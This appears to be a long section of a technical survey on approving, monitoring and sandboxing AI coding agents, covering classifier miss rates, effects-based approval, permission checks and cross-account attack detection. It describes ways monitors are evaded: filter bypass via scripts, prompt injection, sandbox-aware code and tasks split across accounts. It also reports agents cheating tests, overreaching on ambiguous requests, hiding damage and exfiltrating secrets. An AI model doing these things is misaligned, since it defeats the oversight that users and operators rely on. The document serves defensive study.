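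Reviewing every edit would not have fixed the problem that AmPermBench revealed, because the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review. At the same rate, it would also have missed most of the unauthorised edits. Ji and colleagues suspect that it relies on signs of risk, such as a command that affects many targets at once, and does not check whether the user had permission for each target. When the agent worked on shared or production systems, the classifier missed a somewhat smaller share of unauthorised actions (74.7%, compared with 88.1% elsewhere), but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It flagged more of both the authorised and unauthorised actions without being much better at telling them apart.

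To check a target properly, the classifier needs to know who owns it, but that information is often in the tool output that Claude Code removes. Removing the output protects against injected instructions but makes it harder to judge whether an action is authorised. Other evidence could help. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the approver a report of each command's effects. This reduced harmful outcomes inside Claude Code from 14.8% to 10.0% on one benchmark, though both approvers in that comparison ran on an OpenAI model.

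AmPermBench was a stress test, so its 81% miss rate does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. It used simulated systems with stand-ins for the usual commands, which probably led the agent to edit files more often than it would in real work. Another Claude model graded the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44. Each request ran only once. The agent completed 42 of 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

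### Later tests and improvements

Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. In a two-week project, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public and the state of its files, and added rules about handling data. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

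The improvement on new attacks shows that Anthropic did more than block the examples it was given. The improvement came largely from using evidence outside the command, such as whether a repository is public, which can turn a routine code push into a leak. But Anthropic did not report whether the false-positive rate changed, so some of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall. The attacks were also mostly unlike the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, and neither Anthropic nor Ji and colleagues have published a new result for those. Independent testing is awkward because the source code is not public, and *Ajar* (2026) could score auto mode on only some of the calls it used for other defences.

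In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 72 prompt injection scenarios were run ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This was largely due to the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without auto mode. The effect of automated review was easier to measure with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated its reviewer soon afterwards.

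Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. However, users had chosen their own mode, and people who work on live databases may prefer to approve each action. The sessions were also not a random sample, so the gap could partly reflect which ones the safety systems flagged.

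### Longer runs and more output

Auto mode appeals to people mainly because agents can work without waiting for a person. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests the next morning. Nuro's agents run experiments overnight and use the results to decide what to try next, which would be impossible if somebody had to approve each command.

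Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose to adopt it, and they may have been more productive already or had work that suited long unattended runs. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality or how much time colleagues spent reviewing them. A fairer test would be to assign auto mode to some teams at random and measure the useful work they finished and any damage.

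Auto mode is probably safer than switching off the approval prompts altogether, and not much slower. Whether it is safer than manual approval depends on how carefully people read the prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Some enthusiastic users follow similar advice. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call himself when a session can change the company's live infrastructure. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent sends them. Before auto mode existed, he had begun building a tool that would approve the routine 90% of actions automatically and send the sensitive ones to a person. That division keeps prompts few enough for people to read, but it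 works only if the automated approver recognises which actions are sensitive.

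## Judging a command by its effects and by recorded permission

A user asks a coding agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the command "make clean && make". Each project has its own file that defines what "clean" does, so the command might delete only files that the next build recreates in one project but delete the source code and its history in another. An approver that sees only the command can't tell which will happen. It needs to know the command's effects, meaning what the command changes, reads and tries to contact.

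To tell the backup of the customer records from the theft, the approver also needs a record of who permitted the copy.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked the text of commands but not their effects. For example, a rule against the usual delete command does not stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python. In 68% of the cases where a report described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

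### Running the command before approving it

The "make clean" example comes from Wu and colleagues, whose *Shall We Approve?* presents an approval system called Caper. Caper runs each shell command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
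3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report.
4. A language model acting as the approver compares the effects report with the user's task and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The median size is 62.5 KB for the recording, most of it routine activity such as loading program libraries, and 0.9 KB for the effects report. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to other computers, and output. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also lists reads of password files and keys, because a command can read a secret without changing anything. If a program reads a file and then tries to connect somewhere, the report links the two events, although their order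 doesn't prove that the program tried to send that file.

In one test, the agent ran a script that came with the project and whose stated purpose was to check software dependencies. The approver blocked the command because the effects report listed a read of the project's credentials file and attempts to reach three outside addresses. These effects were not apparent from the request or the command.

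Caper's approver also receives the conversation, including the tool output that auto mode withholds from its classifier. This gives the approver more context but also lets an attacker reach it with planted text. Wu and colleagues instruct the approver to treat everything it receives as evidence and never as instructions. They did not test this safeguard against deliberate attempts to fool the approver.

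### Harmful tasks and their safe twins

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks. Each gives an agent a reasonable request in a software project, and the benchmark then checks what the agent did to the project. In 289 tasks, somebody has hidden malicious instructions in the project's files or in command output. In 186, the agent can do the job in a safe way or a risky way. In the other 241, something in the project shows that the obvious way to carry out the request would be dangerous. For example, resetting a database is routine during development but catastrophic on a live system.

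Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on these tasks without an approver. Claude Opus 4.6 did best but still caused harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding runs where it failed to do the task or refused needlessly. Across all the models, the harm rate was highest (82.5%) on the tasks with warning signs, so agents often did not act on relevant information in the project.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands. They corrected scoring rules that had counted some harmless commands as harmful, such as a text search for the name of a file-transfer program. Their agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, so the harm rates below are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues.

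The harm in the second benchmark is hidden inside a tool. In one task, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a program, which deploys the project but also overwrites a source file. There are 102 such tasks, built from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command, but with a tool that does only its job. If an approver blocks the tool in a safe twin, that is a false positive.

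| Approver | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm | Hidden harm: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (mostly fixed rules) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

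None of the other approvers that Wu and colleagues tested got below auto mode's 14.8% on SABER. The difference is much larger on the hidden-harm tasks, where Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and the same command in 1.0% of their safe twins. An approver that sees only the request and command could not block the two at different rates, because their text is identical. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of both. Without the effects report, Caper's own approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

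An agent can still finish its task after a block, because it learns why the command was blocked. In one case, a database migration command would also have deleted three tables. The effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it would probably lose data. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

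Caper does reduce useful work, though. On SABER, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% without an approver to 48.6% with Caper, while the share in which the agent declined or stopped to ask before doing harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Wu and colleagues count both outcomes as safe, so their total barely changes, but declining or stopping leaves the user's task unfinished. Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands on SABER. Since SABER has no safe twins, nobody knows how many of those blocks were mistakes.

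The 1.0% figure is also limited because it counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, only 102 of which were dangerous, so it must have blocked something in at least five safe twins. The hidden harm was also fairly easy to judge once the approver knew about it, because a deployment has no reason to destroy source code.

### Why predicted effects leave false positives

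Caper avoids the waste of running every command twice by keeping the trial run. A simpler system might skip the trial and have a model predict a command's effects from the code. Wu and colleagues tested this by having a model read the command and the files it refers to, up to three levels deep, and pass its prediction to the approver.

| Evidence added to the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
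|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as much as observation did, but left false positives unchanged. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, and an uncertain approver tends to block. For compiled tools, whose code the predicting model could not read, the approver blocked every safe twin. It also blocked half of the safe twins whose code the model could read, so unreadable code is only part of the explanation. When the model predicts that a tool seems harmless, it may have overlooked something, whereas the effects report shows which files changed.

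The changed lines mattered because some tools overwrote a file instead of deleting it. A deletion is obvious from a list of files, but an overwritten file may differ only in size. Without the changed lines, harm from overwriting rose from 3 tasks to 10, and harm from deletion stayed about the same.

The effects report did not make up for a weaker approver. With a weaker model in that role, the report cut blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Given only the command and the effects report, the stronger approver let harm through in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked no twins, a better result than with the whole conversation. This advantage probably would not hold for requests in general, because deleting a file can be the purpose of one task and seriously harmful in another.

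The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the effects report. Taking the snapshot, recording and tidying up added about 0.5 seconds for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A SABER task has about ten commands, so the total delay is roughly 40 seconds per task. Model fees were 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same approver without effects reports and 0.6 cents with no approver. These fees are low for a task that a person would otherwise have to supervise, but the delay would be noticeable on short tasks.

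### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

Caper can restore files in its container but cannot recall a message or an upload, so it switches off the network during the trial run. If an agent tried to copy the customer records, the effects report would list the records and the address the program tried to reach, and nothing would leave the server. But Caper does not rerun a command after it is approved, so a legitimate backup would not reach its bucket either. Wu and colleagues suggest routing network traffic through a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. Some other part of the system would still have to send the real request after approval.

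*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds messages, network requests and other external actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. Suppose an agent reads error logs that contain a key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is normal, but the message may give away the key. The system tracks which results came from which files, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

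Cordon stopped every harmful action in time in all 45 risky workflows, compared with 14 for stand-ins based on existing defences. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would handle other risks. An outbox works well for a message to colleagues, which can wait until the end of a task, but an agent that needs an answer from a remote service can't continue while its request sits in the outbox.

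Waiting is also a problem because the situation may change between the check and the action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to put a dataset into use because it passed validation. Going ahead is unsafe if the dataset then fails a new validation, but safe if somebody only updates its audit record. Both events give the dataset a new version number, so a safeguard that stops whenever the version changes would block safe actions as well as unsafe ones. Checking again whether the data is valid would work better.

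Another approach is to let the agent undo its own damage. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, stores an agent's changes separately from the real files, tells the agent what each command changed, and lets it reverse those changes. The user reviews what remains before it becomes permanent. Agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. On the larger set of 102 hidden-harm tasks, Wu and colleagues found that agents using a version of YoloFS reversed something in 66, and that the damage remained at the end of 35.3% of tasks. That percentage overstates the harm YoloFS would allow in practice, because the experiment left out the user's final review.

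A review at the end cannot undo a password leak, so YoloFS has a separate control that asks the user before an agent reads certain sensitive files. The version that Wu and colleagues tested did not block anything, and on SABER, harm occurred slightly more often with it than with no approver (21.2% against 19.7%).

Observing one run also leaves later runs unchecked. This matters less for files in the container, because Caper keeps the result of the run it observed and checks the next command separately. But a command can install a program that runs later, when no approver is watching. An attacker could write code that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there, or that splits a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark included an attacker who adapted to Caper. Caper also checks only shell commands, so an agent could still do damage with its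 file-editing tool.

### The same operation with and without permission

Caper's approver compares effects with the user's task, but the task does not always determine what is allowed. A user who asks for a copy of the customer records may have no right to release them.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviewing models can use a record of permission. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 scenarios, each with one operation and four versions of the evidence. The operation is permitted under two versions and forbidden under the other two. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is active, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks the operation is therefore wrong half the time. Three security experts labelled the 200 cases independently and agreed on 186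 before discussion.

The table shows how eight combinations of model and instructions performed on the 160 test cases, half of them lawful. If a reviewer gave no usable decision, the system blocked the operation.

| Reviewer | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Lawful operations blocked (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
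| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Two reviewers made no mistakes, so a fairly small model can follow a written record of permission when given one. Qwen3Guard allowed almost everything because its developers built it to detect harmful content, and a refund is not harmful content. PolicyGuard's miss rate and false-positive rate add up to 101%, about what blocking at random would give.

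The perfect scores warrant some caution. Only 24 of the 160 cases concern software operations, and a true error rate of a few per cent could still produce no mistakes in 80 cases. The evidence in each case was also complete and genuine, whereas a company's real records may be missing or out of date.

Jing and colleagues also gave three of the models 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access rules. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which made no errors on the first test, denied 174 of the 767 requests that the rules allowed. One was an employee's request to view an expense claim she had submitted herself. The rules allowed this only indirectly, by letting a submitter edit a claim and an editor view it.

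Software that applies the rules mechanically supplied the correct answers for this test. If a company has written its permissions in a form this software can apply, it can let the software decide and has little need for a model. Models are more useful when the permission is in an email or a contract.

### Blocks that are failed reviews

A safeguard can appear strict because it is malfunctioning. In one experiment, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its decision, all in a fixed format. The system blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but it also allowed only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. In 125 of the 160 cases, the model's answer broke the format, so the system could not read the decision and blocked the operation. The model had correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden operations.

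When the researchers forced the output into the right format, every decision became readable, and the system allowed 71 lawful operations and still no forbidden ones. In repeated runs with more random output, the repaired version let through between zero and six forbidden operations. An operator who counted only blocked attacks would not have noticed the original fault, and users who kept running into it might have switched the safeguard off.

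Compared with asking the model for a bare decision, the repaired version allowed 13 more lawful operations but blocked two that had worked before. One was a $75 refund by an employee with a valid delegation of up to $100. Jing and colleagues recommend that a company choose a set of lawful requests in advance and check that each still goes through after every change to the safeguard.

A common way to make a system safer is to require approval from a second reviewer as well. The second reviewer can only block more requests, so its value depends on which ones it blocks. On the formal access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard caught that one but blocked 171 more lawful requests, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.3% to 23.6%. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight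 more lawful requests. However, Qwen3.5-27B alone would be a better choice than that pair, because it made the same single mistake and approved 109 more lawful requests.

### Checking the agent's stated purpose

An approver can also ask the agent what it is trying to do. The answer is only a claim, but the approver can compare it with the command's effects or with what the user said.

EPISTEME, the harness in which Bobadilla and colleagues made agents declare their purpose, compares that declaration with what the agent's command does. It offers seven kinds of action, three that only gather information and four that change something. If an agent declares that it is only testing an idea and a file changes, the harness records a contradiction. It does the same for a "cleanup" that deletes files the agent did not create. In a stricter mode, it refuses to run a command that the agent calls read-only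 if the command's text contains an editing operation.

In the tests on cheating, the agents' own reasons exposed 44 of 49 runs, and the comparison with effects exposed no others. In the remaining five, the agents gave vague or incomplete reasons. One agent changed a test and wrote only that the test was incorrect.

Extending the comparison to file edits, where most of the cheating took place, would probably have helped little. Most cheating agents tailored their code to a faulty test. An agent can do this and still truthfully declare a lasting change, so a comparison that detects only false labels would not flag the edit.

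In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the agent's stated purpose with the user's words. They used 96 of the ambiguous requests from AmPermBench, the benchmark on which auto mode had done no better than chance. An approver that received the user's messages and the command let unauthorised actions through in 10 runs. When it also received the agent's goal and a quotation from the user that software had verified, the number fell to 2. Telling agents to declare their intentions, with nobody reading the declarations, did not produce this reduction.

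Much of the improvement came from leaving more work unfinished, which happened in 87 runs with the better-informed approver and 76 with the other. After Wang and colleagues clarified a confusing term in the requests, agents acted more often. Unauthorised actions occurred in 18 runs with the stated purpose and 25 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Safely completed tasks fell from 32 to 19.

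They also tried taking the tools away from the planning agent, which instead described each step to a smaller trusted model. The trusted model wrote the command itself and could carry out only the authorised part. When the planner added work that the user had not requested, the trusted model finished the user's own task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for an approver that had to accept or reject whole commands. This method was slow, with a median of 179 seconds per AmPermBench request against 96 for that approver, and it did not reduce unauthorised actions.

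All the unauthorised actions on the clarified requests came from requests that described a group of jobs, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The planner picked the wrong jobs and then named them accurately. Instructing the trusted model to decline when unsure made no difference, because a precise list of jobs with a genuine quotation gave it no reason for doubt. It would have needed to know who owned each job to catch the mistake.

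## Monitoring activity across many steps

Security teams had to find harmful actions among ordinary administrative work long before coding agents existed. Many intruders bring little malicious software and instead use the administration tools already on the systems they break into, a practice called living off the land. Checking a single command rarely exposes them, because legitimate administrators run the same commands.

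Monitoring compares many actions, so it can use their order, timing and destination, as well as the account's history. Suppose an account backs up customer records every night at 2 a.m., from one server to one bucket. One Sunday afternoon, the same account searches the server for keys and then copies the records to a bucket it has never used. Each detail could be innocent, but few legitimate copies would combine them all. An approver that checks only the copy command doesn't see this history.

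### Living off the land

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) and its partners warned that a Chinese state-sponsored group was evading detection by using built-in network administration tools. In a later joint guide, CISA (2024) explains why this works. Defenders often look for known traces of malicious software, such as particular files, but an intruder who uses the system's own tools leaves few of them. Default settings keep important details out of the logs, and the remaining evidence is a tiny part of a huge volume of records. CISA's testers, who imitate attackers, frequently use these techniques, and defenders rarely detect them. In many of these tests, the organisation had no baseline record of normal activity.

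CISA and its partners advise organisations to keep detailed logs in a central store that an intruder cannot alter. The logs provide a baseline of each administrator's usual tools, commands, working hours and machines, and of the order in which programs normally run. Software compares new activity with this baseline and raises an alert when something differs. CISA and its partners also advise analysts to keep refining the alerts so that routine work sets off fewer of them, but warn that none of this is foolproof.

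Scheduled jobs such as the nightly backup are easy to baseline because they run at predictable times, between the same machines and under the same accounts. A coding agent is harder to baseline because it chooses its own commands, and a developer may ask it to fix a test in the morning and move a database in the afternoon. CISA also recommends choosing a small set of administration tools and blocking or alerting on all others. That would reduce false alarms but also remove some of the flexibility that makes a coding agent useful.

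### Alerts set off by coding agents

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026; reprinted in The Hacker News, 2026) shows how often agents' routine work looks like an attack. The study comes from Intezer, a security vendor whose software sorts alerts automatically. Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from companies' security teams. About 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI, and coding agents accounted for most of these.

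| Category | Share of AI-related alerts | Approximate number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | Legitimate activity |
| Risk | 5.8% | 4,200 | Unsafe use without an intrusion, such as running an agent with its permission prompts switched off |
| Attack | 0.02% | 15 | Real attacks |

The confirmed attacks were mostly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and none came from a company's own agent. Investigating every alert about a coding agent would therefore have uncovered no attacks, though it would have uncovered some dangerous behaviour. One agent that needed a single login token wrote every secret in the computer's password store to a temporary file. Another program opened a tunnel from a developer's computer to the public internet.

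Most of the noise came from detection rules that predate coding agents. For example, a ransomware rule fired on the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program. For the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of the AI-related alerts were harmless. These are not false-positive rates, because the study did not count legitimate agent actions that set off no alert. Severity labels didn't help much either. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts rated critical by the software, because a coding agent was setting up its working environment.

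Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without involving a person and passed 5.4%, or about 3,900, to an analyst. The number of these alerts grew nearly eightfold between February and June 2026. Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that companies need help with false alarms, but its examples are specific and fit what one would expect when attacks are rare. More seriously, the study covers only activity that set off an alert, so it cannot show how many attacks the monitoring missed.

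A test can measure misses if the testers know what the agent did. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute tested agents on a copy of its research platform, which runs on AWS. The copy held no real data but had the same detection systems as the original. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. One model found a way to other users' data by chaining five steps, for less than £150.

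A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud environment and had sensors on individual machines, flagged unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials (take on another identity's permissions). Cloud software routinely assumes credentials, so the repetition was probably more revealing than any single attempt.

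AISI reports that the advanced system caught some of the aggressive behaviour, but gives neither a miss rate nor a false-positive rate. The result shows that two monitoring products can perform very differently against the same agents, but not whether the better one would raise few enough false alarms for analysts to rely on it every day.

### What developers and companies can monitor

The developer of a model and the company whose systems an agent touches have different evidence.

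| | Model's developer | Company whose systems the agent touches |
|---|---|---|
| Available evidence | Requests and tool calls from many customers | Logins, file access and network traffic on its own systems |
| Main advantage | Can connect attacks on different companies | Can check who owns an account or bucket and who approved a job |
| Main gap | Rarely knows who authorised an action | Has no record of the same attacker's work elsewhere |

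In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, each target had evidence of only its own intrusion, while Anthropic could compare sessions aimed at all of them. Irregular warns that attackers could prevent such comparisons by dividing a campaign among several companies' models. It wants developers, large companies and governments to share information about unusual patterns, and suggests that developers slow down or freeze accounts whose activity starts to resemble a campaign.

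At a company, an alert may name an employee who did not know that an agent had run the command, because an agent normally works under its user's account. Fishbein notes that before coding agents, activity the user did not know about usually meant that an intruder had taken over the machine. An analyst now has to establish first whether an agent was responsible, which is easier when agents run in a separate environment.

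According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assesses entire operations as well as single requests because it expects some users to combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole. If OpenAI considers an account high-risk, the model refuses a wider range of dual-use security work and the monitors use more context. A separate monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs of misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and intervenes in severe cases.

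### Blocking in time or reviewing afterwards

A monitor can block an action in real time, or a person or program can review the records later. A later review has more evidence and does not delay the agent. Afterward, a developer can close an account or a company can replace a stolen key, but the review cannot undo a data leak. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. OpenAI then added more monitoring of its agents.

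Real-time monitoring requires a decision before the harm is complete, often from ambiguous evidence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests how well monitors do this within a single conversation. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. In some, the user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. In others, a tool's output contains a prompt injection.

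For each harmful transcript, the benchmark marks a window in which a flag would be timely. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts as timely.

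The table gives results for four monitors that all ran on the same model. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judged | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks flagged in time window | Injections flagged | Injections flagged in time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 95.6% | 16.6% | – | – |
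| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Access to the whole conversation raised detection of split tasks from 78% to about 95%. Results also depended on what the monitor was asked to judge. The table has no injection result for the monitor that judged the conversation's purpose, because its false-positive rate never fell below 63%. The harmless transcripts in that test contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent ignored those instructions, so a monitor that reacts to them flags both kinds of transcript. A monitor can tell the two apart by judging the agent's actions.

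Most flags outside the window came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. Blocking the agent at that point would still have prevented the attack, so the low figures for timely flags don't mean that most attacks would have succeeded. But the figures suggest that monitors react to steps an honest user might also take.

Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user made a harmful request and the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A developer that keeps a history for each account might still want these flags, since the user asked for something harmful.

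The monitors would probably do worse in practice. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and the researchers chose the alert thresholds using the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of split tasks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a 10% false-positive rate would also mean more than a thousand false alarms for every attack caught.

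### Tasks split between accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor misses when an attacker splits a task between accounts. In their test attack, one model divided a cybersecurity task among agents in separate accounts and described each piece as ordinary engineering. At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread across accounts.

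They then built a monitor that connects related conversations:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Software represents the conversation as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from any account.
3. If the request is very suspicious, or its group has built up enough weaker evidence from other sessions, a second model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

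The second model reviews only a small share of requests, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. Brown and colleagues tested the system by hiding attacks in ordinary conversations with coding agents and chatbots.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations together | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
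| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations together | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that connected conversations caught more attacks with a similar number of wrong refusals, and caught them about 30% earlier. The catch rates overstate how well both monitors stop attacks, because an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, and an attacker could carry on after a single refusal. In the slowest cases, the improved monitor still let about 25 harmful steps through before refusing one.

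Wrong refusals are also a concern. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means refusing 400 harmless ones. Attacks probably make up a much smaller share of real traffic, and the advantage of connecting conversations shrank as harmless traffic grew.

*TwinGate* (2026) presents a system for finding related requests without using account information. In the paper's tests, the system outperformed three other methods, one of which had a false-positive rate above 10%. Sun and colleagues got worse results when they tested it on different traffic. They looked for settings that blocked no more than 1% of legitimate requests for the kinds of help that attackers also wanted. The settings that met this limit and stopped more than a small share of attacks also blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated, ordinary requests.

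No monitor can reliably reassemble a task if nothing in its evidence connects the accounts that carried out the parts.

### Privacy and analysts' time

To connect requests, a developer has to keep and compare conversations from many honest users, and those conversations may include their employers' code and data. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism. Monitoring by an employer is intrusive in a different way, since the baseline CISA recommends is a detailed record of when and how each administrator works.

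More privacy for honest users can also mean more wrongly blocked requests. Sun and colleagues calculated how many legitimate requests an ideal monitor would have to block to stop every attacker who makes only one attempt. It would have to block about 0.8% of legitimate requests for the kinds of help attackers wanted if those requests came from recognisable, long-standing sources. This would rise to 17.5% if every honest piece of work came from a new identity, because the monitor could no longer treat unfamiliar accounts as suspicious. Reliable identity checks would help, but users would have to give up their anonymity.

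Monitoring also takes computing power, and OpenAI describes the amount needed to check all of Astra's tool use as significant. A company may run out of analysts' time first. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that large organisations receive more than 3,000 security alerts a day and that two-thirds of security teams cannot keep up. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, so a monitor may correctly flag a theft that nobody looks into.

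Fishbein's first recommendation is to adjust the old rules that fire most often on routine agent work. A company that ignored all alerts from coding agents would also miss the agent that copied out the whole password store. CISA's testers often find a similar weakness in organisations that have made broad exceptions for a common administration tool, because intruders can use the same tool to move between machines unnoticed. An exception for coding agents is safer if it covers only a specific action that analysts have already found harmless, on specific machines.

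## Sandboxing the agent

A sandbox restricts an agent's actions whatever the agent is trying to do, so it can stop an upload of stolen customer records without anyone recognising the theft. A monitor that flags the theft after the upload cannot bring the records back. However, blocking all network access also prevents the agent from doing legitimate work, such as copying those records to the company's backup bucket.

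### Limits on files, programs and network

Sandboxes for coding agents usually rely on the operating system, which controls whether a program may open a file or connect to another computer. The harness runs the agent's commands under stricter rules than the user's own programs, and any script or program a command starts inherits those rules. An agent can evade a filter that checks the text of commands by putting the forbidden step in a Python script, but the sandbox's rules still apply to that script.

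Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, describes Claude Code's sandbox. Commands can change files in the current working directory but not outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on connections to approved servers. If a command needs anything else, Claude Code asks the user.

Anthropic argues that limits on network access and file access don't work without each other. Without a network limit, an agent that follows planted instructions could send the user's login keys to an attacker. Without a file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

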